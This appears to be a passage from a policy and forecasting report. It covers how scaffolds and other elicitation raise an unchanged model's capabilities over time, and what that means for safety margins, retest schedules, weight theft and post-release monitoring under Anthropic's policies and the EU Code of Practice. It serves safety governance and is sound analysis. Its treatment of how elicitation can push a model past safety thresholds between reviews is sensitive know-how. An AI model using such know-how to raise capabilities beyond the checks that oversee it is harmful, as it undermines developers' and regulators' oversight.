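Opus 4.7 gained almost 47 points from the better scaffold. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 5 in the plain scaffold added 30. Changing both added 98, about 22 more than the two separate gains combined, and these data are not enough to attribute that remainder to the model or the scaffold. The plain-scaffold scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the others from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The figures are only roughly comparable, because ARC Prize tested Opus 4.7 on unpublished games, the PRO-LONG scores are for 25 public games, and the two PRO-LONG runs differed in prompt and mode of play.

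Public leaderboards usually follow the third curve. On an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores of 43.0% in June 2024 and 53.6% that December, the second at less than a tenth of the cost. It doesn't name the model behind either score, so readers can't tell which part of the system improved. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) names the models, but it compares systems that differ in both model and scaffold. Its scaffold, DreamTeam, scored 38.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5, while another team scored 36.1% with Claude Opus 4.6.

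Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the second and third curves for SWE-bench Verified in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, then made a separate forecast that added the best scores from public leaderboards. The two forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%. This 33-point gap is the difference between weak and strong elicitation of the newest models at a single date, so it can't show how quickly an older model closes such a gap.

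### The forecast by Lifland, Becker and Campos

Eli and Joel tried to estimate the first curve from a dated list of enhancements. They adjusted each compute-equivalent gain to an "average task" and then judged how well it would combine with earlier enhancements of the same type. They expressed this composability as an exponent c on the smaller of two gains:

combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^c

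If c is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if c is 0, the smaller gain adds nothing. For example, earlier scaffolds had a combined gain of 7 when LATS came out with a gain of 20. Eli and Joel set c to 0.4 for this pair, so the new total was 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44.

| Type | Date | Enhancement | Gain | Exponent | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Dec 2021 | WebGPT | 8 | – | 8 |
| | Dec 2021 | RETRO | 2 | 0.2 | 9 |
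| | Feb 2023 | Toolformer | 7 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Prompting | May 2020 | Solved examples | 26 | – | 26 |
| | Jan 2022 | Chain of thought | 3 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Scaffolding | Jul 2022 | CodeT (model writes tests for its own code) | 2 | – | 2 |
| | Oct 2022 | ReAct (alternates reasoning and actions) | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| | Dec 2022 | Parsel (splits a program into functions) | 4 | – | 6 |
| | Mar 2023 | Reflexion (model reviews its failures) | 5 | 0.1 | 7 |
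| | Oct 2023 | LATS | 20 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Solution choice | Oct 2021 | Verifier | 20 | – | 20 |
| | Feb 2022 | AlphaCode's techniques | 3 | 0.1 | 22 |
| | Mar 2022 | Majority voting | 1.5 | 0.9 | 32 |
| | May 2023 | Process supervision | 5 | 0.1 to 1 | 161 |
| Data | Mar 2022 | InstructGPT | 30 | – | 30 |
| | Jul 2022 | Self-written puzzles | 5 | 0 | 134 |
| | Jun 2023 | Learning from a larger model | 10 | 0 | 134 |
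| | Aug 2023 | OctoPack (fine-tuning on records of code changes) | 10 | 0.1 | 169 |

Two entries don't follow the simple rule. Parsel's gain of 4 already includes CodeT's 2, so it only doubles the running total. Process supervision improves verifiers directly, so its full gain of 5 multiplies the verifiers' 20, while the other techniques for choosing solutions are counted at less than their full gain.

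Eli and Joel then combined the five types. They sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised each to a power that shrinks by a constant factor, which they set at 0.6:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

The second-largest type therefore contributes a factor of 21 instead of 161, and the smallest 1.4 instead of 16. If all five gains simply multiplied, the total would be about 860 million. The total rose by about one order of magnitude a year. Eli and Joel also calculated that trend for three other values of the constant. The same formula gives the totals in the middle column.

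| Composability constant | Total gain by October 2023 | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

The trends range from a fourfold to a 40-fold gain a year. Eli and Joel considered all four constants defensible. They chose 0.6 by weighing arguments on each side, spot-checking a few combinations and taking the middle of what looked right.

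### Problems with the trend

Eli and Joel asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. They were unsure where the trend should start and whether it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their formula gives a total of about 160 in October 2021, 8,000 in July 2022 and 45,000 in October 2023. By these totals, growth slowed from 2.3 orders of magnitude a year between the first two dates to 0.6 between the last two.

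The table also contains an unexplained jump. The running total for data rises from 30 to 134 with the self-written puzzles, although their exponent of 0 means they should add nothing. Without the jump, the final total falls from 45,000 to about 19,000, and the slowdown is milder, from 1.5 orders of magnitude a year to 0.8.

Several biases push the trend upward. Newer techniques often use more computation, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. Either a verifier or LATS alone exceeds Eli and Joel's own limit on the cost of an answer, and they acknowledged that their exponents greatly overstate what a fixed budget could achieve. Papers also tend to feature tasks on which a technique works well.

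The list also omits techniques that Eli and Joel missed or whose gain they could not calculate. They expected these omissions to roughly cancel out the growth in computation, but had no data to test this.

They also expected diminishing returns on any one model. These don't show up in the list, because researchers tend to try new techniques on new models. A total of 45,000 is more than four times the limit they suggested for GPT-2's gain in competitive programming. A current model has already had instruction training, so the data category can be left out, which lowers the total to about 11,000.

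Publication dates are a separate problem because they record when someone described a technique rather than when a particular model gained from it. The paper that introduced GPT-3 used solved examples, so GPT-3's users had that gain from the start. PRO-LONG appeared in July 2026, but ARC Prize's leaderboard lists an earlier log-searching agent by the same four researchers, dated March. A paper can also come years before anyone applies its method to a given model. Only repeated tests of one unchanged model show how long a gain took to arrive.

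### Whether gains multiply

Eli and Joel found one direct test of how gains combine. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, ReAct alone gave a gain of about 4x and LATS alone about 400x. If these gains multiplied fully, using both would give 1,600x, and the measured gain was about 1,850x. In percentage points, ReAct added 9, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49, one more than their sum. Eli and Joel had expected LATS to make ReAct almost redundant. However, they suspected that this benchmark suits scaffolds unusually well, and in AlphaCode some added techniques lowered the score.

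A full test of whether two enhancements are composable requires four scores: with neither enhancement, with each one alone, and with both. Fox and colleagues provide all but the first for GPT-5.5. An agent with programming tools but no log scored 24.0%, one that could read the log but had no other tools scored 23.1%, and one with both scored 41.2%. If an agent with neither scored 5.9%, the two separate gains, in percentage points, would add up exactly to the combined gain. If it scored less, the combined gain would be smaller than their sum.

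Two other studies suggest that how well enhancements combine depends on how similar they are. Qian and colleagues had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one. Together, the best scaffolds fixed 97% of the weaker model's original errors, more than any single scaffold did. A system that could choose the right scaffold for each question would therefore beat every individual scaffold, though choosing correctly may be hard. But the repeated training runs in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* overlapped so much that a second run would add little to the first. Those models had only 1.5 billion parameters and all the problems were in math, so the result may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

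### Repeated tests of unchanged models

ARC-AGI-3 has the best public record of repeated tests, because many teams tried scaffolds on the same few models within months. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a result that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved with the company's scaffold on the day the benchmark came out. The model scored 0.25% without the scaffold. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and *Tycho* (2026) describe scaffolds in which the model writes a small program that imitates each game and uses it to plan. The table gives scores on the 25 public games.

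| Model | Date in 2026 | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 March | Symbolica | 39.0% |
| | July | PRO-LONG | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | DreamTeam | 38.4% |
| | May | Executable World Models | 58.1% |
| | July | PRO-LONG | 41.2% |
| | July | NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | ARC Prize's plain scaffold | 13.3% |
| | 9 July | NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
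| | 29 July | Plain scaffold with two settings changed | 38.3% |
| | 29 July | Tycho | 100% |

The two scores for Opus 4.6 are the most comparable, because Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's run under the current rules (it was originally 36.1%) and compared both scaffolds at 500 actions per game. After the large gain on the first day, the score rose only 3.4 points in four months, which is within the normal variation between runs. For GPT-5.5, the highest score dates from May, but this may not be a plateau because later teams worked under tighter limits, such as two hours for the NVIDIA agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the maximum score within weeks, so the public games could not measure any further gain.

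A higher score from extra runs or actions can easily look like progress in a record like this. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with PRO-LONG, but scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took the best of five runs on each game. With Claude Fable 5, raising the limit from 500 to 2,000 actions increased the best-of-two score from 82.1% to 97.4%. Both differences are several times larger than the gap between PRO-LONG and the strongest rival scaffold. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three programming scaffolds and found that the tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

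OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the scaffold. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain the gain. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so the gain didn't require a new technique.

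ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later compared similar settings on unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the plain scaffold and 99.9% with the settings designed for it, at lower cost. Tuning to the public games can't explain this 37-point difference, which came from the same model at the same date. Scores on the public games may reflect such tuning, and teams report most of them without outside verification.

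Some gains on an unchanged model are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. NVIDIA reported 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, against ARC Prize's 30%, but warned that the reasoning setting, agent and test conditions all differed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on programming tests rose significantly when Epoch AI re-tested key models in February 2026, but Epoch AI had changed the scaffold, environment and token limits at the same time.

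Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold. The best scaffolds typically used more computation and prompts written for the benchmark, so this gap also has several causes. It could be a different size for another model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that moving from a bare command line to OpenAI's Codex added 4.2 points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 for its mini version and 14.7 for the smallest version, nano.

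Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds across eight benchmarks but concluded that they could not determine from their data how scaffolds improve over time. The ARC-AGI-3 record only partly fills that gap, because it covers a few months and a single kind of task.

### Steady growth, saturation and steps

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that gains multiply by the same factor every month. Under saturation, the early months bring most of the gain and later ones add less and less. Gains could also arrive in sudden steps, with long periods of no change between them. Simple versions of the three are:

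- steady growth: log₁₀ G(t) = rt
- saturation: log₁₀ G(t) = L(1 − e^(−t/τ))
- steps: the chance of at least one jump by time t is 1 − e^(−λt)

Here G is the gain as a factor, r is the yearly trend, L is the eventual limit in orders of magnitude, τ sets how fast the gain approaches that limit, and λ is the average number of jumps a year. In the comparison below, steady growth and saturation both reach a tenfold gain after a year, and τ is four months. Jumps are tenfold and come once a year on average.

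| Months after release | Steady growth | Saturation | Chance of at least one tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 8% |
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 22% |
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 6.6-fold | 39% |
| 12 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 63% |
| 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold | 86% |

An analyst with measurements only from one year after release could not tell steady growth from saturation, although the two differ twofold at three months and ninefold at two years. When gains come in steps instead, a model that has gained nothing for six months is as likely to jump in the seventh as in any earlier month.

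The ARC-AGI-3 results look most like a step followed by a plateau. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) predicts this pattern, with gains shrinking from round to round within one type of scaffold and the plateau rising when a new type extends what the model can reach. The paper proposes testing this with a fixed model and fixed tasks. Barbaste and colleagues likewise suspect that success rises with a scaffold's complexity but with diminishing returns, though they offer this only as a guiding intuition.

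Since April 2025, METR has compared Claude Code and Codex with general-purpose scaffolds, and the results also fit a plateau for well-tuned models on programming tasks. The height of a plateau depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that raw models were close to the best post-trained ones on a test that relies heavily on factual knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and following instructions.

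These results are consistent with the steady trend that Eli and Joel estimated, because the average of many models can rise smoothly even if each model improves in steps at different times. A total built from papers about many models can also rise smoothly. But an evaluator concerned with one model would be wrong to expect smooth improvement from it.

### Months or effort

A model's recorded performance improves only when people work on it, and a week of heavy work can raise it a lot, so gains may track effort more closely than time since release. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points between weak and strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 points on the hacking benchmark Cybench, probably, they thought, because people had put far less work into Cybench. Opus 4.6's first-day gain on ARC-AGI-3 also fits, since the model already existed but work on those games had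 only just begun.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, gives the clearest curve of gains against effort. It measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one could be recovered by training only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship across several tasks and model families.

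Suppose 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, and the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters. Then 1,000 parameters recover about 81% and 100,000 about 99%, so returns fall quickly once most of the gap has closed.

The horizontal axis of this curve measures only how much of the model someone has to adjust, which is a narrow measure of effort. It doesn't show time, and training ten times as many parameters need not take ten times as long or cost ten times as much. The curve also levels off at the score of a fully fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any further gains that new tools or scaffolds might bring. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds a reason to study such curves. A model with a hidden skill and a model without the skill can start with the same score, but the hidden skill may take very little data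 and computation to bring out. A steep early rise is therefore a sign that the model already had the skill.

The number of months since a model's release is becoming a weaker guide to how much effort has gone into improving its results, because AI agents can now do much of the work. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini wrote scaffolds for itself and raised its accuracy by 0.17 to 0.22. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports on a scaffold for automated post-training that an AI system had refined on earlier training runs. Without further changes, the scaffold raised the average score on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI agents carry out post-training, from 30.3 to 37.2 with one model and from 35.7 to 42.3 with another. In a different kind of engineering, NVIDIA's agent took seven days to explore more than 500 ways to speed up a piece of chip software, which would take a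 team trying ten a week almost a year.

Eli and Joel's trend comes from techniques people developed between 2020 and 2023, so a forecast in months that relies on it could be much too slow. How much too slow depends on the shape of the curve. If agents do this work ten times as fast, then under the saturating curve above, the gain after one month rises from 1.7-fold to about 9-fold, while the gain after a year rises only from 10-fold to 11-fold. Under steady growth, the gain after a year would rise from 10-fold to ten-billion-fold, which is not credible for a fixed model, so returns must diminish, at least at high levels of effort.

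Agents would speed up elicitation less where feedback is slow, as in laboratory biology. Gains also depend partly on calendar time, because new techniques developed for other models become available and computation may become cheaper, so the same money buys more attempts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimate that in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cuts the cost of a given accuracy about a hundredfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary price declines. But effort on an old model may fall once a better one comes out.

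An evaluator can track both calendar time and effort by logging the date, attempts, tokens and staff hours behind every improvement to one unchanged model. Plotting the score against effort gives a growth curve for that model. To convert this curve into a forecast in months, the evaluator has to estimate how much work outsiders will do each month, including work they hand to AI agents, and add a separate allowance for techniques nobody has invented yet.

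## What timing changes in a deployment decision

A developer using a growth curve to make a deployment decision has to know how many months of growth the safety margin must cover. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the margin has to last until the developer can test the model again and, if necessary, withdraw it. If anyone can download the weights, the margin has to last as long as the model is useful to someone. A tenfold margin might therefore be enough for a hosted release but far too small for an open one.

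### What a developer can undo

The adjustment for "n months of elicitation effort" in METR's example protocol depends on what the developer plans to do, such as keeping the weights, using the model internally, deploying it or building a stronger version. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people fine-tuning the model. METR doesn't recommend values for n, but a developer could base them on how long it would be committed to the decision.

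If outsiders find a dangerous enhancement to a hosted model, they could use it until the developer completes its next review and responds. Suppose the developer starts a new round of tests every six months, needs a month to finish them, and needs another two weeks to restrict access. If outsiders find the enhancement just after one round begins, they could use it for up to seven and a half months.

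Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, lists interim steps for a model that turns out to need stronger protections than it has. Anthropic could start with mild steps, such as blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model for one subject, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If these were not enough, it would replace the model with one below the threshold for stronger protections until those protections were ready.

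None of these steps works on copies that other people hold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, lists withdrawal and recall among a company's possible responses, but a company that stops offering a download can't retrieve the files people already have. The Code's monitoring duty also ends when the company retires the model from the market, even though those copies will keep working.

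It is harder to say when a released model stops being useful. One possible cut-off comes from the Code, which exempts a model from its security requirements if at least one model with public weights is more capable. A thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one. But this cut-off covers only the risk that the weaker model adds. That model may still be dangerous, and it may be better at a particular dangerous task despite being weaker overall.

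Theft can turn a hosted model into a released one without any decision by the developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy left headroom in case someone brought the model to a threshold, either by stealing the weights in the months after testing or by modifying the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. It counted only techniques within reach of a moderately resourced group, and acknowledged that such effects were very hard to estimate.

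Withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused. Someone who has used a hosted model to find a serious software flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access. The Code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) analyses reversible and irreversible threats separately for misaligned models used inside the company. Where one successful use could do irreversible harm, the next review offers little protection, so the margin has to be large enough to make crossing the threshold unlikely.

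### How often Anthropic retests

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two changes was enough:

- a rise of at least fourfold in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation

Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for estimating the effect of these improvements more precisely. The policy linked to the survey by Davidson and colleagues for a description of the techniques.

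The trends that Eli and Joel estimated from past enhancements allow a rough comparison of the two triggers. A fourfold gain is 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the time it takes is 0.6 divided by the yearly trend:

| Trend, in orders of magnitude a year | Time to a fourfold gain | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 months | 2.0-fold |
| 1.0 | 7 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1.6 | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold |

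At the central trend, the calendar trigger and the effective-compute trigger lead to a new assessment after similar gains. At the fastest trend, a model could gain more than sixfold from elicitation before a new assessment was due by the calendar, but Anthropic would already have retested it after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

The units match only roughly. Anthropic defined an increase in effective compute as the factor by which a baseline model's training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement, which is close to the definition of compute-equivalent gain. But Anthropic planned to track this measure during initial training, on a weighted set of tests in subjects such as coding and science. Eli and Joel's trend covers the effect on an average task of later enhancements, including instruction training that current models already have.

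Anthropic chose six months more because of the quality of its testing than because of any estimated trend. Its original 2023 policy set a three-month interval and required a sixfold buffer between a model and its threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) describes what had gone wrong. One round of tests finished three days late, and the delay let the teams improve their elicitation. Some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. In one subject, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer.

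A longer interval therefore allows better elicitation, which reduces the headroom left at the start, but the extra three months also give outsiders more time. At the central trend, those months multiply headroom by 1.8, so the longer interval reduces total headroom only if the additional work recovers more than that factor. The threshold is 1.4 at the slowest trend and 2.5 at the fastest. Anthropic gives no figure for how much its teams recovered.

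How long the old buffer would have lasted also depended on what else changed. If the model had stayed the same, a sixfold buffer would have lasted about nine months at the central trend. If further training had already raised effective compute fourfold, the remaining factor of 1.5 would have lasted about two months.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new text contains neither trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

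Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30-day provision might cover newly discovered abilities in an existing model, but neither provision mentions elicitation, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to try new techniques on an unchanged model before each report. The six-month rule was crude, but under it the passage of time was a reason to test again.

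Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used a buffer in a similar way. Its tests were meant to raise an alarm early enough that a model would not reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At Eli and Joel's central trend, three months amounts to a factor of 1.8, so elicitation would have used only part of a sixfold buffer between rounds.

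Governments may have much less time with a model. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models for at most 30 days before release. Government testers could do a lot of elicitation in that time, but they would have to forecast how gains accumulate over the following six months.

### European margins and the missing risk tolerance

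The European Commission's text requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for later improvements, errors in the assessment, and protections that people might circumvent or disable. A developer has to decide how these allowances interact before adding them together. For example, if users are likely to bypass a filter within weeks, the margin on the model's underlying ability has to be larger.

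The Code is more specific about timing. Before release, a company must give the EU AI Office details of its margins, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail, and the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. It must update this information if the model's abilities change materially, for example because of more training, new tools or a larger inference budget, which are much the same causes that produce headroom.

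The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models. A model is exempt if the company will release a more capable one within a month, if it counts as similarly safe to a reference model, or if its abilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed since the last update. A company could argue that a model with unchanged weights meets this last condition even if outsiders have built a much better scaffold for it. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of a regular review, and it fits poorly with the Code's examples of material change.

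Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policies give a maximum acceptable probability of crossing a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this gap across the industry. The researchers, at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

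Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and point out that better scaffolding can make new protections necessary even if the model stays the same. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what a company would do. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its score implies. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

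The lack of a stated risk tolerance matters for timing because a forecast gives only a probability. A company that accepts an 11% chance of crossing a threshold would need a very different margin from one that accepts at most 1%. As an example of a tolerance, METR proposes that each laboratory impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime. METR suggests that this might require keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale below 0.1%.

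### How large a margin has to be

A simple model shows how the period and the shape of the distribution affect the margin. Let M be the margin in orders of magnitude, r the yearly trend, t the period in years and s the spread of possible gains around the trend. If the gains follow a lognormal distribution, then:

chance of crossing = 1 − Φ((M − rt)/s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With a tenfold margin (M = 1), a trend of one order of magnitude a year and an assumed spread of 0.4, the typical gain after three months is 0.25 orders of magnitude, which leaves a margin of 0.75. That is 1.875 times the spread, so the chance of crossing is 3%. It rises to 11% after six months and 50% after a year, when the typical gain equals the original margin.

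A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale has heavier tails and gives 8%, 15% and 50%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two trends, with the lognormal figure first and the Student-t figure second.

| Trend, in orders of magnitude a year | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% / 6% | 4% / 9% | 16% / 20% |
| 1.0 | 3% / 8% | 11% / 15% | 50% / 50% |
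| 1.6 | 7% / 12% | 31% / 33% | 93% / 88% |

At three months, changing the distribution matters about as much as changing the trend, but by six months the trend matters far more. After a year, changing the distribution moves the result by at most five percentage points, while changing the trend moves it from 16% to 93%.

The spread is constant in the model, so there is some chance of crossing even on the day of the test (0.6% for the lognormal and 4% for the Student-t). This is reasonable if much of the uncertainty is about what the evaluator has already missed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 36 points (in the original scoring) on the first day of ARC-AGI-3, which shows how much can be missed at the start. If the uncertainty instead builds up over time, with the spread growing as the square root of the period and reaching 0.4 after a year, early crossings are much less likely, and the chance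 at three months is about 0.01% for the lognormal and 1.7% for the Student-t.

An analyst can also start from an acceptable probability and work out the margin:

M = rt + qs

The value of q depends on the distribution and the accepted risk. For a 10% risk it is 1.28 for the lognormal and 1.64 for the Student-t. For a 1% risk it is 2.33 and 4.54. With the central trend and a spread of 0.4, the required margins are:

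| Accepted chance of crossing | 6 months, lognormal | 6 months, Student-t | 24 months, lognormal | 24 months, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 14-fold | 330-fold | 450-fold |
| 1% | 27-fold | 210-fold | 850-fold | 6,600-fold |

Extending the period from six months to two years multiplies the margin by 32 in every case. Replacing the lognormal with the Student-t multiplies the margin by 1.4 if the developer accepts a 10% chance of crossing, but by almost 8 if it accepts only 1%. The distribution's shape therefore matters most when the period is short and the developer wants a very low risk. Over long periods, or when the developer tolerates a moderate risk, an error in the trend or the period matters more.

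Under METR's illustrative limit of 0.1% on total risk, a developer can easily face a deadline that depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a model that had crossed the threshold would have a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe before the developer could withdraw it. To keep the total risk below the limit, the chance of crossing must stay below 5%. With a tenfold margin, the developer would have to complete its next review and any withdrawal within about four months under the lognormal and within three weeks under the Student-t.

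### Early gains and late gains

These calculations use a steady trend, but the record for single models looks more like a jump followed by a plateau. The saturating curve from the last section also reaches a tenfold gain after a year, but most of the gain comes in the first few months. With the same tenfold margin and a lognormal spread of 0.4, the chances of crossing are:

| Months after the test | Steady growth | Saturation |
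|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 13% |
| 6 | 11% | 32% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 99% | 55% |

A developer that assumes steady growth would therefore underestimate the risk from a hosted model and overestimate the risk from an open one. For the hosted model, replacing steady growth with saturation raises the six-month risk from 11% to 32%, a larger change than replacing the lognormal with the Student-t. For the open model, the limit on gains matters more than their yearly rate. If the typical gain levels off at about 11-fold, gains are unlikely to exceed a 100-fold margin however long people work on the model. If the typical gain instead keeps growing tenfold a year, it reaches 100-fold in two years.

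The pattern of growth also changes how much a developer should worry about theft, and better security is worth much more if the model can keep improving for years. Suppose the margin is 100-fold and there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and works on them for two years. Under steady growth, the hosted model has about a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold within six months. The thief would have a 50% chance of crossing it in two years, so theft adds a risk of 1%, about a hundred times the risk from hosting. Under saturation, the risk from hosting is about 0.16% and theft adds only 0.02%.

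The amount of work done in six calendar months can also vary widely. METR's n measures months of effort, while Anthropic's old rule was based on calendar time. If AI agents did elicitation ten times as fast as the teams behind Eli and Joel's trend, a fourfold gain at the central rate would take about three weeks.

### Monitoring in place of a long forecast

A developer could try to avoid these uncertainties by watching the model after release and acting when its abilities approach the threshold. The case for monitoring is strong for a hosted model because the developer can rerun its tests with each new technique, follow public leaderboards and forums, and pay outsiders to report what they find. It then has to forecast only as far ahead as the time it needs to respond.

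In the model above, a six-month period and a 1% risk required a 27-fold margin under the lognormal. If the developer could detect and respond to a change within one month, the margin would fall to 10-fold. Repeated tests of the same model should also reduce uncertainty about its abilities. If they halved the spread to 0.2, the margin with a one-month response would be 3.5-fold under the lognormal and 10-fold under the Student-t. Reducing the spread helps as much as reducing the delay, and makes the choice of distribution less important.

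Monitoring alarms can also reasonably be set to trigger early, because the first response need not be expensive. METR recommends setting conservative thresholds for early tests and, when a model crosses one, often pausing to develop better tests before paying for costly protections. A false alarm then causes some delay. Pausing works less well if competitors gain from every pause, or if customers already depend on the model.

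These benefits depend on short delays, and public assessments can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a similar delay applied to elicitation, a model's compute-equivalent gain could double in that time at the central trend. Anthropic may have noticed changes sooner than an outside reviewer could publish them.

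The European deadlines for reporting serious incidents are shorter. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property. But these periods start after the harm has happened, when the company learns of its model's involvement. An attacker who keeps a scaffold secret could use it for months before then.

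To find problems earlier, the European Commission's text has companies give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. The evaluators also receive versions with the fewest protections, unless a model counts as similarly safe to a reference model. A company can delay publication of their findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, but it can act on the findings during that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun such an arrangement. Evaluators in that position could learn of a new technique before a formal report is due.

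Forecasting lets a developer act before anything dangerous happens, but the forecast may be wrong. Anthropic recently relied on a forecast for its automated research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed that it had judged the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Headroom is a different quantity, but a developer could write its elicitation threshold the same way.

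The Code likewise requires companies to respond when it is foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and to use monitoring results in estimating when models will reach higher levels of risk. A developer can monitor a hosted model frequently and use a short forecast to cover the delay before it can respond. Once weights are published, monitoring can warn the public or help the developer with its next model, but it can't undo the release. The developer therefore needs a good enough forecast for the model's whole useful life before it publishes the weights.

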